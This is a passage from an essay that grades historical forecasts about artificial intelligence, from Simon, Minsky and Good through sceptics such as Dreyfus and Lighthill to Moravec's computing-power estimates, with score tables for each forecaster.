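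There was an argument for this belief. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, offered their programs as a theory of how people solve problems, supported by what psychologists already knew. If a program reasons the way a person does, its methods might carry over from one subject to another, as a person's often do. But nobody had shown this by November 1957. Newell and Simon's own attempt at a program for problems in general came later, and their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* is dated 30 December 1958. Each program that Simon described at the banquet did one kind of thing. Edge's *Smart Machines*, a much later account of the field, complains that chess programs couldn't read, reading programs couldn't prove theorems and theorem provers couldn't play decent chess. A listener in 1957 could have made the same complaint from Simon's list.

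The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print within months. He and Newell both worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, so he was well placed to know about the programs. Bellman (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, advised anyone who wanted honour as a prophet to follow the "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. He also thought it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what those words meant for a machine. His joke makes a fair point about incentives, since forecasters get attention for a bold prediction at once and have to answer for it only years later, but it doesn't address how hard chess is.

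In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell read Bellman as charging that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and they answered each charge in turn. They said the words they had chosen meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". This is clear, but it makes their position harder to defend, because a person who learns can learn much more than the difference between two letters.

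Hans Berliner, a leading chess player who later studied at Simon's university, had a more specific objection. In a memoir reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he recalls laughing at the forecast. He had read about the RAND chess program and thought its play was nowhere near a master's, let alone a champion's. The program had never played a tournament game. Berliner wrote this after Simon's death in 2001 and dated the address to 1956, so hindsight may have influenced his account. But his reason doesn't depend on his memory, because Simon had claimed only that programs knew the rudiments of chess. Any strong player could have told Simon how far that was from the world title, and strong players are among the experts whose knowledge counts in judging a forecast about chess.

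The chess prediction came true on 11 May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match that Hoekenga describes in *Mind over Machine*. Simon remarked that he had been off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. He was also wrong about the method. Berliner notes that Deep Blue won by brute force, searching huge numbers of positions, and did not play in the human style that Simon's psychology called for. The win therefore gives little support to the 1957 argument.

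The psychology prediction did better. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely place for the new ideas to catch on, the computer ran for 83 hours in an average week of 1965–66, and 56 of those went to debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969, nobody there was using it to simulate thought. Psychologists accepted the new ideas from the late 1970s, once they had their own computers. Simon was right about where the subject was going, but he expected his colleagues to follow about a decade before most of them did. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism*, written in 2019, counts only the chess prediction as having come true. That gave the psychology prediction too little credit even then, and the theorem prediction has since come true.

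Simon later defended the predictions in two ways. He told Berliner that such predictions were important because they "galvanized the field" towards certain goals. That is a good reason to announce a goal, but it doesn't make the goal likely to be met, and his audience in 1957 thought they were hearing a forecast. In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He added that in the same position he "would make them again, and for the same reasons".

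Predictions that missed by decades hardly seem highly successful. The claim about reasons is more interesting, because it defends the process rather than the outcome, and it is partly right. The programs of 1957 were good evidence that computers could do things people had thought of as creative, and a forecaster with the same evidence could again expect computers to play excellent chess one day. But the evidence did not support a ten-year deadline. Simon could reasonably have put the chance of a computer champion by 1967 at one in ten.

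Simon and Newell earn 4 points out of 12. The chess claim on its own would get full marks for clarity, but the claims about music and psychology are vague. The two men get no points for confidence, and none for revision because Simon's next major forecast, in 1960, was even bolder. The four misses nearly count as one, since all four predictions relied heavily on the same belief about heuristics.

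### Minsky's generation

In 1967, the year Simon's deadline ran out, Minsky wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he meant some time in the 1990s.

Researchers had learned a fair amount since 1957. They had programs that proved geometry theorems, improved at games with practice and handled simple English sentences. Minsky had said in 1961 that the IBM 704 was solving problems an order of magnitude harder than it had two or three years before. Even Berliner was changing his mind, and he recalls that by 1967 the "formidable work" of the programmer Richard Greenblatt had encouraged him to try writing a chess program.

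One of the most celebrated successes was weaker evidence of expert play than it looked. In 1962 a draughts program by Arthur Samuel of IBM beat Robert Nealey, who was described at the time as one of America's best players. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* uses Chinook, a far stronger program from the 1990s, to analyse the game. The game was level until Nealey moved his last defender off the back row and gave the machine a king for nothing. A good player who read the moves in 1967 could have spotted the blunder without Chinook, because guarding the back row is among the most important principles of draughts. An evidence file for 1967 should therefore record Nealey's bad mistake alongside the win and not treat the win as proof of expert play.

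There was also bad news by then. No computer was close to the world chess title, a critical official report on machine translation had come out the year before, and Hubert Dreyfus had published his attack on the field's methods. Programs had improved within narrow subjects, but there was little sign that skill in one subject helped with another, and Minsky's forecast covered nearly every subject. By calling the existing programs "the beginnings", he assumed what he needed to show, that they were early versions of general intelligence and not just good programs for particular tasks.

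Some people close to the work did not see the trouble coming. Muehlhauser quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who remembered visiting MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and finding it in "explosive growth". Hillis noticed that the methods broke down on larger problems only when he joined the laboratory a few years later. If the laboratory still looked like it was thriving in 1974, Minsky's optimism in 1967 was excusable.

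In 1961, Minsky said that machines "may" surpass people "within our lifetime". Six years later he was convinced, and he gave a shorter period, although the evidence in between was mixed and his friends' best-known predictions had just failed. The forecast was unreasonable at the confidence he stated. It earns 2 points out of 12, partly because it was a passing remark near the start of a textbook rather than a worked-out case.

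### Good's moving dates

Good, who had been a codebreaker in the Second World War, forecast the arrival of very capable machines at least four times.

| Year | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, with a range of about 1972 to 1989, if anyone built it within a century |
| 1962 | Machines that set off an explosive development in science | 1978 |
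| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | "More probable than not" within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years |

Good based his 1962 argument, which Muehlhauser quotes, on evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were in human form. Good reasoned that the main problem was therefore to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts. A machine as capable as a baby would then cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a little more than the baby machine. People could educate this machine and ask it to design a better one. He put the total cost at about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

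Good's argument is better reasoned than anything in Simon's address or Minsky's sentence, because he sets out the steps and a critic can attack each of them. But the argument is about which stage is hardest, and it doesn't support the date of 1978, which he offered "for what it is worth", as a guess.

Good made the 1965 claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he based on talks from October 1962. It fits his 1959 forecast almost exactly, though it sounds less optimistic than his earlier date of 1978. If "odds on" means 60%, as before, and his range of 1972 to 1989 covered about two thirds of the remaining possibilities, then the chance of a machine by 2000 was about 58%, or more probable than not.

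Good's move to 1994 was a real change of mind. On the same assumptions, a forecaster who expected the machine around 1979 and saw none by 1970 should have moved the date by less than a year for that reason alone, because hardly anyone would have expected it by then. Good moved it by about 15 years, to a date outside his original range, so he must have concluded that progress was slower than he had thought.

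His own argument supported that conclusion, because it required machines to match a lizard before they could match a baby, and in 1970, with eight years left, nobody had built a machine with a lizard's abilities. Good revised his forecast well before the deadline, when he could still have kept quiet and hoped to be right. The revision was sound but probably too small, since he still allowed only 24 years for everything and the hardest stage remained undone. He also doesn't seem to have based the new date on the lack of a machine with a lizard's abilities. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) refers to "a previously published argument" for an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. It also proposes an association to deal with the dangers of such machines, so he evidently took the forecast seriously.

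Good earns 7 points out of 12. His dates were too early and his ranges too narrow, but he defined the machine he was predicting, gave odds and changed his mind.

### The grades side by side

| Feature | Dartmouth | Simon and Newell | Minsky | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable claim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Relevant evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stated bridging assumption | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer to critics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
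| Proportionate confidence | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Revision | Doesn't apply | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 of 10 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The gap between Minsky's and Simon's scores is too small to mean much. Good's point for answering critics is the most arguable score. He gets it because several sections of his 1965 paper deal with how a machine could represent meaning, a problem that doubters of machine translation were also raising. Dartmouth's 2 for confidence is also open to challenge, because a grader who reads the proposal as promising the whole list of tasks would lower it to 1.

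All four get the same middling score for evidence, because they all relied on what machines had done on easier tasks. They differ most in how much confidence they drew from it. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider made a more careful forecast from much the same evidence as Simon. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He allowed five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers, which left 15 years to use it, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

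### Could anyone have known that seeing is harder than algebra?

A possible defence of all the optimists is that nobody had yet discovered Moravec's paradox, that seeing and moving are often harder for computers than algebra. Anyone who ranked tasks by how hard people find them would have expected computers that could do advanced mathematics to master vision and ordinary speech soon.

Armstrong and colleagues think this was a natural mistake in 1955, when nobody had reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence was much harder than the mathematics computers already did. The defence is convincing for that year. Hardly anyone had tried to make a computer see or read, so people could judge a task's difficulty only by how hard humans found it. Early results on vision even looked encouraging, since by 1957 a program could tell an O from an A. That was only two letters, but a listener at Simon's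 banquet had no way to know how long the other 24 would take.

People are also poor judges of what their own minds do. McCarthy later remarked, in a passage quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, that human chess players routinely use something like alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut that lets a program ignore any line of play that can't affect its choice of move. Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and other early chess programmers didn't notice this, although people play chess slowly and deliberately. If they missed a step in their own conscious reasoning, they were unlikely to guess how much unconscious work goes into recognizing a face.

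The defence gets weaker within a few years. In 1960 even Simon expected machines to take much longer to match human eyes, hands and legs than to match human problem solving. By 1961 Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, was listing pattern recognition among the things computers did unusually badly. These remarks show that perception was difficult for the programs of the day, but someone could accept that and still believe that the same methods would eventually handle it.

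The strongest evidence against the defence is Good's 1962 claim that most of the work lies in reaching the lizard, and that the step from an ordinary baby to Newton is small. This is very close to Moravec's paradox. The claim was unproven, since evolution may have taken so long over simple animals for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to copy, and in 1962 there were no seeing or walking machines to test the idea on. But it was a good reason to doubt that success at draughts and logic meant much for the rest of intelligence. Good failed to draw the obvious lesson about dates, and still expected the whole sequence to be finished in 16 years.

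The Dartmouth proposal's optimism is excusable because nobody knew at the time how hard the problems were. Simon and Newell have the same excuse in part, though chess players could have warned them about chess. Minsky could not plead ignorance in 1967, because Good's argument and Shannon's doubts were both in print by then, and translation researchers had spent years finding out how hard ordinary language was.

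## The sceptics, 1961 to 1973

While Simon, Minsky and Good were forecasting very capable machines within decades, a few people argued that the field was much further from its goal. Events seemed to prove them right for a long time, but a sceptic can be right by luck, as Ben was when his plane ran late. "Not soon" is also a safe prediction for most hard problems, so the sceptics' arguments need the same grading as the optimists'.

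### Pierce and Shannon on the 1961 panel

In 1961 John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, opened a lecture on computers by admitting he was no expert on them. He described what the programs of the day could not do. In the discussion afterwards, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, John McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it assumed that computers would stay as they were. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted".

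Minsky then offered some bets. He thought the IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. He even thought it possible, though he doubted it, that a 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Pierce asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" It was the right question, because Minsky had given no date and so could not lose. Pierce said that he did not know what would happen and made no forecast that could be graded. That was sensible, because he had heard two experts express confidence but offer very little evidence.

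Claude Shannon, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, was on the same panel. A friend of his had drawn a chart of computer scientists, from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought computers were already close to thinking. The friend put Shannon slightly towards the thinking end, and Shannon put Pierce near the middle. Neither man ruled out the possibility that machines could think.

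Shannon started from the optimists' best argument, which was that a computer can imitate any other machine, so if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it. But he noted that imitation usually makes a process much slower, and that somebody would first have to describe the brain in exact detail, which nobody could do. Computers and brains also seemed to work very differently. A brain can cope with many faulty parts, while one wrong connection usually makes a computer malfunction. Much of the brain also seemed to be active at once, unlike a computer, which did one small operation at a time.

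Shannon concluded that recognizing patterns and translating languages "may require a different type of computer", in which large groups of components would work together and no single component would have a simple job of its own. He thought the parts might be available within a decade but that designing the machine would take "very penetrating insights". Two years later he added that first-rate translation would need a program with at least a primitive notion of meaning. He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs in the next ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells, which then had a few thousand cells at most.

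This was good reasoning from the evidence of the time. Its weak point is the step from "the brain is built differently" to "the machine may have to be". Today's language models spread their work over huge numbers of simple units, much as Shannon imagined, but they run on digital chips, a possibility he left open by writing "may".

### Taube's argument from Gödel's theorem

In the same year, the librarian Mortimer Taube published one of the first books against AI. His main argument, like that of J. R. Lucas, used the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems to conclude that machines could not be intelligent. Muehlhauser objects that human brains are intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem, and asks why a machine couldn't be too. Taube never seems to answer this objection.

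Taube also argued that translation needs intuition, because words don't match one to one across languages, and that computers can't have intuition. He again supported the second claim mostly with Gödel's theorem. Muehlhauser couldn't follow the next chapter, in which Taube seems to argue that machines can't learn and then accepts that some programs had learned to play draughts. Muehlhauser gave up after four chapters.

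Taube's argument about machine translation did not depend on how translation programs worked or where they failed, so it would have been equally strong if translation had succeeded in 1965. He can look prescient because machine translation disappointed for decades.

### Dreyfus's report for RAND

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT, and his brother Stuart worked on computers at RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert through Stuart as a consultant to evaluate its AI research, including Newell and Simon's. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who had early success with quicksilver and then spent centuries failing to make gold.

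He began with results, and found the same pattern of early progress followed by stalling in most of the field:

| Area | What programs had managed | Where things stood in 1965, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|
| Games | In 1956 a program beat a weak player at chess on a small board | No program played even amateur chess, and a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's in 35 moves |
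| Problem solving | The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems in logic | Newell had written that most problems in organizing such programs remained at least partly unsolved |
| Translation | A mechanical dictionary worked by 1954 | After about $16 million of government money, programs still couldn't choose the right meaning of a word from its context |
| Pattern recognition | Programs read Morse code and hand-printed letters | No machine could read a wide range of printed pages, though one researcher had promised this within two years in 1957 |

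Dreyfus also collected failed forecasts. One came from Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry. He wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 no machine was doing so.

Dreyfus then tried to explain the stalling. When a chess player says "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", the player hasn't checked every piece in turn. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus thought players first notice a promising area through a vague awareness of the whole board, which he called "fringe consciousness", and only then calculate. He thought people can also tell what is essential in a problem, and can understand a sentence well enough while leaving it partly ambiguous. "Stand near me" means one thing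 to a child in a crowd and another to a colleague at a nuclear test site, and neither needs an exact distance.

Dreyfus's best example came from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. A boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. A program would need the sizes of toy boxes and both kinds of pen, and countless other facts for other sentences. Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving a computer a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". Dreyfus added that even if someone could write all the facts down, neither a person nor a machine could search the list every time a word was ambiguous.

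This is an excellent account of the programs of 1965. It identifies a specific difficulty, shows why a bigger dictionary won't fix it and draws on the experience of people who had tried. But Bar-Hillel had also suggested a possible solution. He did not believe that machines would ever translate consistently well unless they could learn "in a sophisticated sense". Dreyfus considered this but wrongly rejected it, arguing that learning a language already requires the human abilities that computers lack. Today's language models routinely handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's, and they learned to do so from large amounts of text, without anyone having to list facts such as the sizes of pens.

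Dreyfus made a similar leap with Shannon's idea. Shannon had said that such tasks "may" need a different type of computer, but by the end of the report Dreyfus was citing him for the view that the machines "must be" entirely different from digital computers. Dreyfus concluded that computers were close to the limit of what they could do. He wrote that researchers could now do "nothing directly" towards building intelligent machines, though he supported work on people and computers solving problems together.

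### The replies to Dreyfus

Newell and Simon criticized the report vigorously, as Brey recounts. Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert wrote the longest reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). It is rude throughout, but Papert found real mistakes. When one method failed, Dreyfus tended to conclude that every method would. He wrote about searching a list as though a computer could only go through it item by item. He treated difficulties that Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs as obstacles for all programs. He also drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

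Papert also rejected the use of introspection, because how it feels to play chess doesn't show how a machine has to play it. Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov supports him, because it relied on the brute-force counting that Dreyfus had thought hopeless without a human sense of the board. By 1968 a computer had already beaten Dreyfus at chess, while one of his papers was in press. That loss doesn't show that Dreyfus had misjudged the programs of 1965, but it does suggest that the boundary was further away than he thought.

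Papert's answer to the charge of stagnation was weaker. He compared AI to aviation, where early inventors built whole aeroplanes and later engineers worked on specialized parts. He argued that outsiders mistake this maturity for a standstill. That can happen, but Dreyfus judged the field by its researchers' own forecasts. Papert wrote two months after Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer chess champion had passed without one, yet he thought Simon more open to the charge of underestimating the field than of overestimating it.

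McCarthy replied much later, in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986). He accepted the two brothers' history of the field as "approximately correct as far as it goes", and added that he had thought AI would probably be a difficult scientific problem ever since he proposed giving programs common sense in 1958. That is hard to reconcile with Moravec's report that McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. McCarthy was recalling his views after nearly thirty years, so his account is weak evidence of what he expected at the time.

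### Should readers in 1965 have believed Dreyfus?

Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions astoundingly prescient and think he was often right for the right reasons, but they argue that readers in 1965 had good grounds to discount him. He was an outsider with no relevant expertise who directly contradicted the experts, and philosophy had contributed little to AI outside logic. His claims about the mind sounded plausible, but plausible claims are often false, and his were supported mainly by his own judgement. They think computer scientists should have accepted that he might be right about some things and watched to see whether the pattern of stalling continued.

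Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics until he read Dreyfus's report. He now guesses that he would have found it compelling in 1965 if he had read it then, but he acknowledges that he might have deferred to the experts, been put off by Dreyfus's loose use of "digital computer", or never opened a philosopher's report on computing. He thinks AI researchers barely answered Dreyfus and often misrepresented him in ways that anyone could detect by checking the report.

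Armstrong and colleagues mostly ask whether to trust the author, while Muehlhauser asks whether the argument was good, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Armstrong and colleagues also advise judging a non-expert's prediction on its argument alone, which favours Muehlhauser's view here. A reader didn't have to trust Dreyfus about translation, since Bar-Hillel and the Harvard researcher Anthony Oettinger had both worked on it and published gloomy conclusions. Nor did a reader have to trust him about chess, because Newell, Shaw and Simon had called the existing programs mediocre. Dreyfus relied mainly on his own judgement only when he moved from these programs to all digital computers, so a careful reader in 1965 could have accepted the first half of the report and doubted the second.

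### The 1966 report on machine translation

The National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) came to a similar view of translation in 1966. Pierce chaired the committee, so its view wasn't wholly independent of his. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the committee found that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine and saw no immediate prospect of it.

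This is a good example of a limited claim, covering only a particular kind of text and the near future. Unlike Taube or Dreyfus, the committee did not say there that machines could never do the job. Bar-Hillel and Oettinger had already explained why the remaining problems were the hard ones. In 1972 Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, wrote that nothing since had shaken the committee's conclusion.

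According to the same textbook, the American government responded to the finding by cancelling all its funding for translation projects. The finding was a good reason to stop paying for translation systems that were supposed to be nearly ready, but a poor reason to abandon research on language. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, who was no great admirer of AI, later called machine translation a technological failure but not an intellectual one. Its researchers had learned, for example, that a program can't finish working out a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning.

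### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests for AI funding, and its chairman asked Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

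- **A, advanced automation**, aimed to replace people at useful tasks such as reading print, translating or assembling products.
- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system**, used programs to model how brains and minds work.
- **B, the bridge**, which he also called "building robots", covered programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. Examples included playing games, stacking blocks and solving puzzles.

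He approved of A and C, which had clear aims and some respectable results. He thought B was worth funding only for what it contributed to the other two, and that it had contributed little. Without B to connect A and C, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

Lighthill's general explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program has ten choices at every step and tries every sequence of choices. Six steps give a million sequences, and twelve give a trillion. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. He thought the explosion had defeated theorem provers and every other attempt to handle a large body of knowledge by general rules. Heuristics helped, but in his account a heuristic was mostly human experience that a programmer had put into the machine.

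He reviewed the evidence area by area and found that speech recognition worked only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Recognising printed letters had been surprisingly hard, and handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". Ordinary control engineering, by contrast, had produced an automatic landing system for aircraft that had to show a failure rate below one in ten million. After 25 years of work, chess programs played at the level of good county club players in England, and masters beat them easily. Even that strength came largely from the people who had worked out how the programs should value each position.

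Lighthill also looked at the two best counterexamples. A program called Dendral worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. He agreed that it did well, and credited the detailed chemical knowledge its makers had given it. Terry Winograd's program, which held typed conversations about blocks on an imaginary table, had revived many researchers' hopes. Lighthill admired it, but noted that it needed a large computer and was slow even though it dealt with only a few blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent researchers from extending the method to a much wider subject.

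Some scientists told Lighthill in letters that human-scale, all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He sided with those who thought it unrealistic to expect, before the end of the century, general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge. He expected AI to break up over the next 25 years, with each part joining the field that used it, and he refused to speculate beyond 2000.

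### The replies and the cuts

In his reply, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland redefined B as basic research into how intelligent behaviour is possible, whether in brains or machines. He pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and had developed heuristics to deal with it. Nobody could yet say how much heuristics would help, and he admitted that no one knew how to make a program invent its own.

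Donald Michie, who had founded an AI group at Edinburgh, compared its robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' work but had not asked for their opinions. Michie had a stake in the matter, since his university wanted the council to buy it an American computer. Needham broadly agreed with Lighthill and thought several ideas credited to AI had come from elsewhere.

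McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* makes Sutherland's point more sharply. Lighthill's three categories had no place for what McCarthy considered AI's main subject, the structure of information and of problem solving. His example was chess, which seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. On automatic landing, he replied that AI would be needed to land a plane on a dirt strip with cows, potholes and no radio beam. He wrote that the field had recognized the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning".

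That last reply proves less than McCarthy wanted, because researchers can know about a problem and still underestimate it, and he conceded that some had briefly expected too much of general heuristics. He also explained how several bad forecasts came about. Every so often, a researcher invented a general scheme, such as Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, and believed that any knowledge would fit into it. This led to forecasts that might have come true if the scheme had worked. McCarthy, one of AI's founders, was describing the optimists' bridging assumption and admitting that it had failed. He had also bet the chess master David Levy £250 that chess programs would improve enough to beat him by 1978, a bet McCarthy later lost.

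In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory on BBC television. An overview published with the *Lighthill Report* says that his survey caused "a massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. One history that Muehlhauser cites says the government ended support at all but two universities. Lighthill had offered his survey as a "highly personal view" to be read beside specialist reports, so the council relied on it more than he had asked. The damage was mostly limited to Britain. Another history describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years for AI, though the boom was in programs for narrow tasks.

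### Which of Lighthill's arguments held

The combinatorial explosion is a mathematical fact, and it still defeats any program that tries every possibility, but it isn't a limit on machines in general. People face the same explosion and manage, so there must be some way to avoid most of the search. Lighthill could fairly say that nobody had found one by 1972.

Lighthill's claim that programs succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge was also true of the programs he studied. It stopped being true once machines could learn that knowledge. By the late 1990s American banks were using trained neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and beat one of the strongest conventional programs. Lighthill had reported only that learning was not considered applicable to computer chess "at present", which was accurate.

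Lighthill's forecast for the rest of the century was sound and came true. The weakest part of the survey is his case against category B, which doesn't follow from the forecast. Even if general intelligence was at least 28 years away, someone had to study how it might work, and slow progress towards a distant goal is poor evidence that the subject doesn't exist. He also suggested that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth, which didn't help his case.

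### Grading the sceptics

| Feature | Shannon | Taube | Dreyfus | Lighthill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable claim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Relevant evidence | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stated bridging assumption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer to critics | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Proportionate confidence | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Revision | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | 0 | Doesn't apply |
| Total | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 10 |

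Dreyfus's 1 for confidence is a compromise between the 2 he deserves for saying that existing methods would stall and the 0 he deserves for saying that digital computers were near their limit. He gets 0 for revision because, according to Papert, he was still judging chess programs by a game from 1960 when much better programs existed. Armstrong and colleagues add that he later denied having called AI achievements impossible, which isn't the same as admitting that he had gone too far. Taube's grade is based on Muehlhauser's account of four chapters, and a reader of the whole book might raise it a little.

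Three of the four sceptics did better than most of the optimists, largely because they looked at the hard tasks themselves while the optimists looked at easier ones. Their predictions were also easier to get right. In the comments on *AI prediction case study 2*, a blog version of Armstrong and colleagues' chapter on Dreyfus, one reader calls him a stopped clock. If 75% of cases fall into one class, a program that always names that class is right 75% of the time without examining any of them. Someone who always says that AI will fail gets a similar record without any insight into AI.

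The objection that a constant sceptic will sometimes be right is a good reason not to treat Dreyfus as a gifted forecaster. It doesn't undermine his account of why translation had stalled, because predicting failure every time would not have produced that explanation. The blog post makes much the same reply. The objection does work against Taube, who offered only a conclusion.

### Fifteen hours or forty

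Muehlhauser tried to estimate what he would have believed at the time. If he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours in the 1950s or 1960s, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have shared their optimism. If he had spent more than 40 hours on it with a serious aim, such as advising a large funder, he thinks his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus.

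If that is right, it counts against the optimists. Simon and Minsky had spent years on the subject, and Minsky had heard Shannon's doubts in person, so they could have found contrary evidence that an outsider could have found in a week. It also suggests that a funder who relied on a few conversations with leading researchers could have been misled in good faith. The view Muehlhauser thinks 40 hours of study would have led to is still moderate. Shannon expected progress and Pierce didn't know, so neither supports the idea that the evidence of the 1960s showed human-level AI to be impossible.

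But the hours are guesses that Muehlhauser made in 2016, when he already knew which forecasts had failed. He could go almost straight to Shannon and Dreyfus because later historians had picked them out. A reader in 1965 would have had to find them among many other papers, without knowing which would matter. Apart from Shannon, Muehlhauser found no AI scientist of the period who had published a pessimistic forecast, so someone who wrote to ten researchers might have heard ten hopeful answers or none at all. Fischhoff's students couldn't set aside the outcome of a war they had only just read about, and Muehlhauser had known for years how the AI forecasts turned out. He says he will never know what it was like to read Dreyfus without that knowledge. The real figure could easily be 100 hours, and even unlimited reading might not have been enough for someone who trusted experts more than philosophers.

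## Forecasts based on computing power

Papert had criticized Dreyfus for judging every possible computer by the small machines of his day. Some later forecasters based their predictions on the growth of computing power, and theirs are the old forecasts that look best now. They estimated how much computing a human brain does, then extended the trend in the price of computing to predict when a machine that powerful would become affordable. The method is easy to use because it doesn't require knowing how the machine will think, but that is also the main reason to doubt it.

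### Moravec and the retina

In the early 1970s, Hans Moravec, a student of John McCarthy, tried to make a computer judge distance from pairs of images. The laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do this in real time. McCarthy thought that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only ideas, joking that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his own view went against the orthodoxy of the time.

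In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, which picks out edges and movement in what the eye sees. Robot vision programs do a similar job, so he could compare the two. He put the retina's work at a billion operations per second, which he noted in *The Universal Robot* was the power of a Cray 2, one of the world's leading supercomputers. Going by the number of neurons, he took the whole brain to do about 10,000 times as much:

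10⁹ × 10⁴ = 10¹³ operations per second

In the mid-1980s, a workstation costing tens of thousands of dollars performed about a million operations per second, ten million times too few to match the brain. Moravec had found earlier that transistors were getting 100 times cheaper every decade. At that rate, a ten-million-fold improvement takes 35 years, so a workstation at the same price would match the brain in about 2020. Moravec himself predicted 2020 or 2030 for a $10,000 machine, and he expected a $10 million supercomputer with the same power before 2010.

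Large errors in the brain estimate make little difference to the date. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the date moves by five years. He later raised his estimate tenfold. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) allows a million detections per image, 100 instructions for each and ten images a second, which again gives a billion operations per second for the retina. But this time Moravec scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and multiplied by 100,000.

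His hardware forecast came true early. In 2004, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured the combined system's speed at more than ten trillion operations per second.

Moravec's forecast for AI is often misremembered. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) imagines a conversation in which Moravec predicts "strong AI" for around 2010, but that was Moravec's date for the supercomputer. According to a description of the book from the Social Science Research Council, he expected machines to equal people within forty years, or by 2028. In a later article, *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

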